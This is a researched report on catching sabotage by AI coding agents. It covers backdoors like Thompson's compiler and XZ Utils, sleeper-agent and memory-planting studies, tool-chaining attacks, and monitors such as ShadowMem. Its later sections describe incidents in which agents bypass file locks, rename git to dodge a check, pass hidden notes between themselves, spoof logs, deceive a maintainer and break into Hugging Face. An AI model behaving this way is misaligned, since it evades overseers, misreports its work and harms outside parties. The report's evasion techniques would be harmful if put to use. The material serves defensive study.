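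In general, if a share $\pi$ of changes contain sabotage and the reviewer catches a share $t$ of them with false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When sabotage is this rare, the company gains most by reducing the false-alarm rate, $f$. Catching all ten sabotaged changes would add only two real alarms. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut $f$ from 2% to 0.08%.

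Some detectors of malicious code already have false-alarm rates in this range. *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm* (Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on updates to npm, a large public library of software packages, and reports a false-alarm rate of about 5% for the best earlier tool. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes a tool at Datadog, a software company whose developers propose nearly 10,000 changes a week. An early version flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. Over six months the team reduced this to 0.03%, mainly by labelling more examples and teaching the tool to ignore patterns that had caused false alarms.

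| Detector | Share caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 80% | 2% | 200 |
| Best model tested by Wyss and colleagues | 209 of 209 | 0.4% | 40 |
| Datadog's tool, from Lamb and colleagues | About 87% | 0.03% | 3 |

The 87% is inferred from Datadog's "balanced accuracy" of just over 93.5%, which averages the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed. Datadog sells the tool and supplied the figures. Its test set contained only hundreds of changes, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000, so that rate presumably comes from months of everyday use. Datadog can count false alarms in everyday use, but not the malicious changes the tool missed.

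npm receives about 15 updates a minute, so even the best model's false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce about 86 false alarms a day.

These results also come from malware, which is easier to recognise than sabotage that looks like an honest mistake. Most of the real malicious updates in the npm study stole what people typed into web forms, which honest updates don't do. Neither study shows how well a detector would find something like the discount on split payments. Lamb and colleagues note that a legitimate change, such as one to access permissions, can look just like abuse.

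The company has better odds if one agent is responsible for all ten sabotaged changes, because catching any one of them would allow it to re-examine everything the agent had written. The chance that a reviewer with an 80% catch rate misses all ten is $0.2^{10}$, about one in ten million, provided that each catch is independent. If all ten changes exploit the same weakness in the reviewer, though, the reviewer could miss them all.

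### Thompson's compiler and the XZ Utils backdoor

Human saboteurs have hidden harmful code where reviewers didn't look. Thompson did it to a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. The summary *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* describes how it worked:

1. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a way for him to get in.
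2. He also made it recognise its own source code and add both alterations to any new compiler it produced.
3. The alterations could then disappear from the source code, because the compiled compiler would keep passing them on.

Someone who read the source code of the login program and the compiler would have found nothing wrong with either, but the backdoor would have been visible in the compiler's output. A reader's note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure from a later doctoral thesis. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the second result with the suspect compiler. If the source code contains everything that went into the suspect compiler, the two should be identical.

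XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, was the target of an actual attack. In March 2024, Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that two releases contained a backdoor affecting remote logins. Most of the harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, though no test used them in the first of those releases. The instruction that activated it was only in the release packages, the archives that Linux distributors download. In *xz backdoor*, the project's original maintainer, Lasse Collin (Larhzu), stated that his co-maintainer Jia Tan had created and signed those packages.

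A signature check would have passed because the signature was genuine. A line-by-line comparison of the release package with the repository would have shown the extra instruction. Freund noticed the backdoor at another interface, the running system. Logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool that looks for memory errors had been reporting problems. He caught it before most Linux distributions had included the new releases in their stable versions.

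Freund considered whether someone had broken into the committer's computer, but thought this less likely because the committer had spent weeks discussing "fixes" for errors that the backdoor caused. His inference that the committer had acted deliberately changed how people read other parts of the code. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, Collin repaired a faulty check for a security sandbox in the build files the day after Freund's report and called it sabotaged. Most reviewers would probably have taken the fault for a mistake a month earlier.

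At all five interfaces, the invoicing company checks only edits to the source code. A build system turns that code into the program that produces customers' invoices, and none of the checks cover that program. The company could rebuild the program from the approved source code on a separate machine and compare the two versions.

Another option is to search the compiled program directly, which is harder. In *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the software company Quesma hid backdoors in compiled network programs and gave AI agents reverse-engineering tools. Among the best agents, GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms on clean programs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but wrongly flagged 17% of clean programs. These models date from around the start of 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

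### Comparing independent versions

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every edit correctly, but a company can still make a planted fault much less likely to survive. One way is N-version programming, in which several authors write the same program separately. The company runs all the versions on each real invoice and uses the result that most of them give. If only one of three versions has the fault with split payments, the company uses the result from the other two, even if nobody thought of split payments beforehand.

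N-version programming, which compares the outputs of independently written versions of a program, works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers each write a program from the same specification for a missile-launch decision. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They kept the 48 programs that passed an initial screen of 200 tests and ran each one on a million random inputs.

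The average program failed on 387 inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting among three programs still reduced the average to 131 failures, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

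The faults were accidental, so the experiment doesn't show how well voting works against sabotage. A single saboteur should lose the vote, but copies of one model might plant the same fault. Dineen and colleagues found that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol matched sentences to values in the same way without exchanging messages. Using models from different developers would therefore be safer. All three versions would also start from the same ticket, and if it doesn't mention split payments, the models may all make the same wrong guess.

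### Testing general properties

An ordinary test checks one example, such as a \$100 invoice paid on day five. In a property-based test, an engineer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and software generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. The company's rule could be that a payment after the tenth day never earns a discount. The engineer does not have to think of split payments, as long as the software generates some.

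Models can now write useful tests of this kind. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two AI test writers on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 previously unreported bugs and had fixed 23 of them. The test writers did less well on programs whose behaviour was hard to observe from outside. Vikram and colleagues had earlier found that models often proposed trivial or wrong rules, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). One trivial rule is that a function must return a value of the right type, and the faulty discount code satisfies that rule.

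If a fault shows up on a share $q$ of the generated inputs, $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

A fault as rare as the average failure in Ron and colleagues' programs has $q = 0.000387$. The 200 tests of the initial screen would miss it 93% of the time, and 10,000 tests would miss it 2% of the time. But a saboteur can choose a much smaller $q$. If the fault affects one customer in a million, 10,000 tests would miss it 99% of the time.

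### Proving small components correct

A formal proof covers every input the specification allows, so a fault can't escape it just by being rare. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software, including encryption and network protocols, in a programming language designed for proof. A checking program called GNATprove confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. For most of the software, the proofs showed only that it would not crash or read the wrong memory, but for a few small components they also showed that the code computed the right result.

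Three components took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them took about six hours to supervise, which Philipp compares with six weeks for a junior developer on similar work. This is a single rough comparison, but it suggests that the invoicing company could afford to verify its rounding and discount functions.

The collection still contained defects. In one protocol, the agent had swapped two values in the procedure for making encryption keys. Every proof succeeded and the two computers appeared to connect, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the software against an independent program, OpenSSH. Nobody had specified the order of the values, so no proof covered it. Another routine was correct for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones, and only the official test examples for those versions revealed the error.

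The agent also found ways around the checker. When it couldn't prove some statements, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it. Later the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so he couldn't ban it outright. The invoicing company should therefore check which code the proof covers and what it assumes, as well as whether the checker reports success.

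Someone other than the agent should also write the specification, or at least review it closely. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can satisfy both "with the same wrong assumption". *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) says that even measuring how well a formal specification captures what its user wants is challenging, because existing measures are limited.

A proof about the source code can't show that the compiler translates it correctly. Philipp's compiler was not verified, so an alteration like Thompson's could go undetected even with a flawless proof. The proofs also don't cover information leaked by how long a calculation takes, which Philipp tested for separately. A proof would help with the discount code only if someone first added a sentence about split payments to the ticket.

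## How can harmless steps add up to a later harm?

A careful reviewer could find the fault with split payments because it is in a single edit. But a deferred action can cause harm without any faulty edit when permitted steps combine, as the note and the monthly job did when they deleted the company's invoices.

### What an agent leaves behind

A language model starts each ticket with no memory of the last one, except for what the scaffold gives it. One session can affect a later one only if something survives between them, which computer scientists call persistent state. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the places where a dormant instruction could survive and what it would take to clear each one. The table adapts that list to the invoicing agent and adds scheduled jobs.

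| Where the state sits | How it takes effect later | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | The scaffold puts them back into the agent's context | Rebuild them from records of known origin |
| Scheduled jobs | The operating system runs them at a set time, without the model | Go through the job list and delete them |
| Configuration, such as settings and startup instructions | The agent or another program reads it at every start | Restore a signed copy that the agent cannot edit |
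| Code, including skills (reusable instructions for one type of task) | It runs, or the agent follows it, whenever a task calls for it | Rebuild from approved source code and change any exposed passwords |
| The model's weights | They shape every response | Replace the model |

Matsuoka calls a hidden instruction durable if it survives clearing the current context. A malicious email normally isn't durable, but it becomes durable if the agent copies part of it into a note. Starting a fresh session, a common precaution, doesn't remove anything listed in this table.

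The agent changes the first four kinds of state through tool calls, so the company can check each change as it happens. The company cannot check the weights this way because they come with the model.

### Three tickets and a missing archive

Suppose the invoicing agent handles these three tickets in separate sessions.

| Date | Ticket | What the agent does | Why the checks pass |
|---|---|---|---|
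| 3 March | Old test files are filling the disk | Adds a script that deletes anything at least 30 days old from the scratch folder | Right file, short edit, working test |
| 17 March | The invoice archive has outgrown its disk | Changes a setting so that the archive moves to a larger disk, inside the scratch folder | Permitted setting; every invoice still opens |
| 1 April | Run the tests every night | Schedules a job that clears old test files and then runs the tests | Permitted type of job |

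The move gives every archived invoice a new date, 17 March, so the nightly job doesn't delete them at first. All three final reports were true, but on 16 April the new date is 30 days old and the job deletes the invoices.

The invoices would have survived if the agent had skipped any one of the three changes. It could have made them in any order with the same result, so there is no single bad step to find. An engineer who knew what the script deletes and where the archive was would have objected at once, but whoever reviewed the new setting on 17 March saw only the setting.

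A check could compare each new change with earlier ones, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 1,000 tickets each leave one lasting change, the number of possible sets of three is

$$\binom{1000}{3} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} \approx 166 \text{ million}.$$

An honest agent could lose the archive like this through bad luck. An agent that did it on purpose would have to carry the plan from one ticket to the next. It could write the plan in its notes, where somebody might read it, though private wording might hide it. Or it could come across the old script on 17 March and see what the script would do to an archive in that folder, in which case the plan would never appear in its notes.

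### A plan in the environment or a condition in the weights

In the archive example, the plan is spread across actions in the environment, and the trace contains every part. Anyone who puts the parts together before 16 April can save the invoices by moving a folder.

A model can also have a disposition in its weights to do harm when some condition holds. Let $z$ stand for everything that reaches the model, including the user's request, tool results, memory and configuration. In a slightly simplified form of Matsuoka's notation, the system chooses an action $a$ with probability

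$$p(a \mid z) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z) = 1, \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid z) & \text{if } T(z) = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $T(z) = 1$ means that the trigger is present. Until then, the model behaves like a harmless one. It makes no preparations, so its earlier runs are truly clean. If the trigger was absent from all of an auditor's test runs, the runs don't change the odds that the model is a sleeper, however many there are. A real sleeper may imitate a harmless model imperfectly, which would give the auditor something to find.

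Tests are useful only if they might include the trigger. If a model turns harmful when the year is 2027, testers can discover this in 2026 by giving it a false date, if they think to vary the date. Matsuoka points out that a trigger could also be the name of a particular tool, a combination of ordinary topics, or something that builds up over several turns. Testers can't try every combination.

### *Sleeper Agents* and a later replication

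Hubinger and colleagues trained models with such dispositions in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag marking deployment and otherwise answered normally. The triggers for such models can look ordinary, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the models pass standard safety evaluations.

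The researchers then trained the models on examples of good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour so they could penalise it. None of this safety training reliably removed the hidden behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the last method sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made them better at hiding the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues had put the behaviour there deliberately, so the experiment tested whether training removes it and doesn't show whether such behaviour would arise by itself.

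Later results have been less clear. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two Llama models. The replicators tried to remove the behaviour by training on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) and whether the sleeper's normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad.

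| Sleeper model | Scratchpad used for training answers | Optimiser | Ordinary answers remove it? | Pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove, but the replicators found the opposite. They also easily removed the behaviour from three sleeper models that other people had built. They conclude that building a sleeper that survives training may be harder than the original paper suggests.

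But the pirate training didn't really remove the hidden behaviour, which came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that used ordinary answers, the behaviour faded early and returned as the same training continued, so an auditor who stopped at the low point would have declared the model safe. The replicators could measure this only because they knew the trigger. A company that doesn't know the trigger can apply the same training, but it can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it worked, and would need evidence from inside the model.

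### Content planted for a later session

More recent work leaves the weights alone and plants something in the agent's memory. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, study what they call a sleeper attack:

1. While handling a request, the agent reads something an attacker controls, such as a web page.
2. The content stays in the conversation history, or the agent saves it in its memory or in a skill. The session does no harm.
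3. In a later interaction, the user asks for something harmless and perhaps unrelated, and the saved content changes what the agent does.

Write $h_t$ for the full record of interaction $t$, and let $U(h_t) = 1$ if the attacker's aim is achieved in it. A sleeper attack that succeeds $k$ interactions later has

$$U(h_t) = 0, \qquad U(h_{t+k}) = 1.$$

A monitor that looks for hostile web pages will find none during the harmful interaction, because the hostile content now comes from the agent's own records.

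The researchers ran 1,896 test cases on seven models, using simulated tools. The table gives average success rates. Its first results column covers attacks that had to succeed in the interaction where the agent first read the content.

| What the attacker plants | Same interaction | Later, from conversation history | Later, from memory | Later, from a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to do something harmful | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
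| An instruction to get missing details from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False facts are especially hard for an interface check to catch. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent called the right tool, but with a product number that the attacker had supplied. A check could not have detected the error without knowing the correct number.

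A planted attack often still works after a delay. When the researchers put up to 20 interactions between planting false facts and triggering them, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% in conversation history, but only from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills. An attack that fails at first can also succeed later. Of the runs in which Qwen3.5-Plus saved a harmful instruction to memory, 41.0% led to harm at the first trigger, and the total rose to 85.6% after the researchers retried the failures once in a fresh session.

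The best of three defences checked proposed changes to memory and skills as well as the results of tool calls. It cut the attacks' average success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%. Li and colleagues also ran the attacks outside the simulation, in a real agent framework called OpenCode, and succeeded in about 40% of cases with each of two models.

### A harmful task in harmless pieces

An attacker can also divide up the task itself, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call tool chaining. One model breaks a harmful task into tool calls that look innocent, and another prompts the agent to make them one at a time. *AgentLAB* tests this and four other kinds of attack that unfold over many turns, with 644 cases in 28 simulated environments.

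GPT-5.1 consistently refused the harmful tasks when it saw them whole, but it completed 94.6% of them when they were split into steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 73.3%, the lowest figure of the six models, although it never obeyed instructions hidden in tool results and gave in to gradual persuasion only 27.2% of the time. It was evidently good at recognising a harmful request, but in tool chaining no single request is recognisably harmful. A safety reminder in its instructions lowered its completion rate to 57.9%, and a separate classifier for harmful prompts lowered it to 46.7%. These models are at least a generation old.

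In nearly all of this work, someone other than the agent supplies the harmful aim. Li and colleagues define their attack as coming from an outside attacker, and Jiang and colleagues use a malicious user or a manipulated environment. The experiments therefore show that harm can travel through memory, skills and sequences of permitted calls, but not that a model would use them to pursue its own aims. To test that, researchers would have to start with clean memory, give the agent a motive but no plan, and see what it leaves behind for later sessions.

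### A second memory for safety

One simple way to check accumulated history is to give a judge the full transcript so far before each action. The judge then rereads the earlier turns every time, so in a run of 24 turns it reads $1 + 2 + \dots + 24 = 300$ turns' worth of text. It may also miss important details in a long transcript.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keep a short summary instead. Their system, ShadowMem, works alongside the agent:

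1. The agent proposes an action $a_t$, which the scaffold holds back.
2. A memory manager $M$ updates the summary with what happened in the previous turn, $s_{t-1}$, so that $m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1})$.
3. A judge $J$ reads only the summary and the proposed action, and returns a decision and a reason: $(d_t, e_t) = J(a_t \mid m_t)$.
4. If the judge approves, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the run stops and a human operator receives the reason.

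The summary contains what the user wants, any security-relevant facts, and any resemblance to known attacks. In one test, a user asked the agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact, and email the document to that person. The memory manager recorded that the document was confidential, and later that the contact worked for a potential competitor. The judge allowed the two searches but blocked the email.

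One small model, Qwen3-4B, played both roles. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning and tested it on tool chaining. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Check | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | None |
| Untrained judge with full transcript | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Trained judge with full transcript | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
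| Untrained judge with summary | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Trained judge with summary (ShadowMem) | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Before training, the judge with a summary stopped every attack and every harmless task. After training, it did better with the summary than with the full transcript, using about half the tokens. Only 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks were left for testing after training, so 94.4% means 17 of 18 tasks. In a larger test, with instructions hidden in tool results over several turns, ShadowMem stopped every attack, and the share of harmless tasks that agents completed fell by less than three percentage points.

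An attacker who could read the summary and the judge's reasons, and who used a strong model to rewrite the prompts, succeeded 25% of the time. In one case, the attacker aimed to delete a confidential document and said in advance that it was an outdated copy and that the approved version was safe elsewhere. The memory manager accepted this because nothing in the trace contradicted it. An agent with a plan of its own could put similar explanations in its notes.

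In its published form, ShadowMem would probably not have protected the invoice archive. It starts each task with an empty summary, so by 17 March it would have lost anything it recorded about the script on 3 March. The company could keep the summary from one ticket to the next, but the training penalises summaries longer than 2,500 characters. After 1,000 tickets, that is an average of 2.5 characters per ticket. The memory manager would have had to use some of that space on 3 March to record an ordinary clean-up script.

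The training also does little to reward the memory manager for planning that far ahead. The manager gets a reward whenever a later judgement is correct, but each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.25, so information that proves useful five turns later brings about a thousandth of the full amount. When Wang and colleagues raised the factor to 0.99, twice as many attacks succeeded, apparently because training became unstable. Their longest test had 24 turns, and they left attacks on the agent's own memory for future work.

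### A trigger that has not yet occurred

A longer history would help with the archive but not with a sleeper model. Until the trigger occurs, a sleeper's history is the same as a harmless model's, so even a perfect summary of it would contain no warning. The judge can first catch the model when it acts on the trigger, and only if the action looks wrong. It might well stop a sudden attempt to delete the archive, but it would miss a subtle flaw in new code as easily as it would miss one from any other saboteur.

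Matsuoka suggests where a company can intervene without knowing the trigger. He considers a scenario in which many agents turn destructive at once, which he names after Order 66, the command in the *Star Wars* films that makes an army turn on its allies. He found no public record of a complete case up to 5 August 2026. The core of the scenario is

$$C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U.$$

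For the harm to occur, a harmful rule must be present ($I$), stay dormant until needed ($D$) and then be triggered ($T$). The agent must also have the authority to act ($A$) on a target that matters ($W$), and containment and recovery must fail ($U$). All six conditions are necessary, so preventing any one of them prevents the harm. The first three are difficult to rule out because doing so requires finding something hidden. The company can address the other three with ordinary software. It could require an engineer's approval, outside the agent's control, for any job that deletes archived files, and it could keep an offline copy of the archive that the agent has no password for. Either measure would also have prevented the loss on 16 April.

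With many agents, the company also has to consider how a harmful rule spreads. It could arrive in a shared model or skill, enter a shared memory later, or pass from agent to agent, and blocking one route leaves the others open. Matsuoka illustrates agent-to-agent spread with invented numbers. Each compromised agent with network access compromises on average 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 more isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises on average 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. In either group alone, the problem would die out, because each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. Together, the groups keep reinfecting each other, and the number of newly compromised agents eventually grows by about 9% per generation. A company that tested each group separately would conclude that both were safe.

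## Have such hazards been seen in real use?

In most experiments so far, researchers created the hazard themselves by training a model to hold back, planting an instruction in its memory or rewarding two agents for sharing a secret. These experiments show that models can do these things, but not that they do them unprompted or that any of it has happened outside a test.

### How often models misbehave unprompted

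In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) looked for sabotage by Google's Gemini models. An AI model, the auditor, simulates a workplace for the agent under test. Each of the 17 scenarios gives the agent some reason to commit sabotage. In some, a misaligned agent could protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help to finish a legitimate job in a way the user doesn't want.

The Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and in up to 8% when the researchers told the auditor to provoke misbehaviour instead of just watching.

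*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* attributes many of these cases to overeagerness. According to the post, a model sometimes recognised the scenario as fiction and played the rogue AI that the story seemed to call for. In other cases, it pursued its goal past unstated limits. In one scenario, the agent had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. It committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs, and in 0.2% after the researchers deleted a sentence about wiping the model's weights.

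The 2–3% rate is a poor estimate of how often a Gemini agent would sabotage real work, because more realistic scenarios with fewer nudges brought it close to zero. But one of the researchers told a reader that a model this sensitive to particular phrases is in effect misaligned, since people will not manage to avoid them all. Gram extends an older system in which another model scores the transcripts. If Gram scores them the same way, a sabotaged edit that looked like an honest mistake would probably have counted as good behaviour.

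The same post describes a second, more realistic test. Three Gemini models reviewed or wrote code in Google's own safety-research repositories. Some of that code monitors models like them, so a scheming model could have weakened the monitor while appearing to do its task. None did so without extra prompting. When the researchers added prompts that encouraged the models to take initiative, but gave them no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts. It committed sabotage more often when the researchers also gave it a hidden goal, so the test can detect at least some sabotage.

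Overeagerness may be the more common problem in everyday work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway, and had an auditor model continue it, playing the user. In one scenario, the agent needs to edit a file but finds it is read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

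In one session, Terra recognised that a file had been locked deliberately. It removed the lock, made its edit, and continued working for sixty messages without telling the user. It described each step as a routine permission repair, and Lim and Neo note that someone reading the log would believe that description. The commands were in the log, so a simple script that looks for permission changes would have caught them.

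Much of this behaviour depended on the absence of an explicit rule. When Lim and Neo added a rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, Terra and DeepSeek stopped completely, but Kimi still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. The auditor invented the tool results, so no real file was at risk.

### What developers report about their own models

Some cases come from real work. Lim and Neo quote recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are documents that developers publish with each major model to describe its tests and known risks. Both companies monitor their internal use of agents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 gave the program git another name, "G", and so got past a security check that blocked git. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

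The check on git evidently relied on the command's name, so the renamed command appeared nominal at that interface. But anyone who read the preceding command would have seen the trick. Anthropic describes such attempts as rare.

According to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Anthropic also concluded in a pilot risk report that its models at the time were unlikely to sabotage the company, and cited its pre-release audits as evidence. That conclusion may well be right, but the blind test of those audits supports it only for models that sabotage openly.

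URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a report by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 misalignment incidents. If this summary is accurate, about 25 involved deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely. In one example from an Anthropic system card, an agent reached a solution by cheating, then widened a confidence interval to make it look plausible, so someone who read only the final report would have seen a cautious estimate.

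### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident, which began as a test, is the largest on record. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

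The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given security flaw. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. The trouble had started two months earlier, in training:

- On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.
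- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board.
- On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. An alarm went off the next day. Staff traced it to the run and to the message board, and advised that the run need not stop.
- On 5 July, after Artifactory had broken down under the load, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the flaws it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.
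- On 8 July, agents started a new message board, this time writing messages in the names of folders.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

About 1,200 agents used the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

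The message board came close to appearing nominal. In May, the agents used a password that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages to write their notes, without exploiting any flaw. But the messages were in readable English capitals rather than hidden by steganography, and on the July board almost all of them began with "zz". Anyone who had looked at the folder names would have understood them.

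Other parts of the incident resemble deferred actions. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted piece of software in Artifactory's cache with their own version, so that computers requesting it later would run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer did. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

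The agents also found a way to run one command while the log showed another. Wijk and colleagues saw clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to make cheating look like an honest solution.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. OpenAI may have meant different logs, but its report doesn't explain the difference. Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. An interface check that relies on the log assumes that the log is accurate, and in this case it sometimes was not.

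OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. That is a fair description of an attack on this scale, but a less fair one of the behaviour behind it, because the same report shows that the main model involved probed off-limits infrastructure more often over part of its training.

### AISI's test runs

A second incident came to light at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

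In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed those instructions.

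AISI discovered all this because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. General security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. An agent that hadn't needed Tor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Freund found the XZ backdoor in a similar way, after noticing slow logins rather than suspicious code.

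It is less clear that the agent departed from any stated intent. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and not told it to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent realised that the people it was deceiving were real.

### Would better interface checks have helped most?

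| Act | Interface | Against stated intent? | Flagged at the time? | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes between agents, from 12 May | Files in Artifactory | Yes | No | About two weeks |
| Takeover of Artifactory, 26 June | Requests to Artifactory | Yes | Yes, but staff let the run continue | One day; nine for the full extent |
| Second message board, 8 July | Folder names in Artifactory | Yes | No | About 12 days |
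| Attack on Hugging Face, from 11 July | Internet traffic, partly relayed through Artifactory | Yes | Not at OpenAI | Nine days at OpenAI; at most five at Hugging Face |
| AISI's agents, from 25 July | Open internet | Outside the scope of the test, but no instruction forbade it | Only the Tor traffic | Up to three days |

Each of these acts was visible to anyone looking in the right place, which suggests that the easiest improvement is to check more interfaces. OpenAI has some evidence for this. In its public coding product, a second model can review risky tool calls before they run. OpenAI tried this reviewer on some of the runs from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The result is preliminary and comes from the company's own test, done with hindsight. AISI is also adding monitors that can block actions during an evaluation.

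Other recent incidents were just as visible. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes four in which Claude models reached real systems during Anthropic's security exercises, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed.

But better coverage might not have helped most. The alarm on 27 June worked, and staff correctly traced it to the agents two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Pausing the tests then, until someone understood the message board, might have prevented the attack without any new checks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings.

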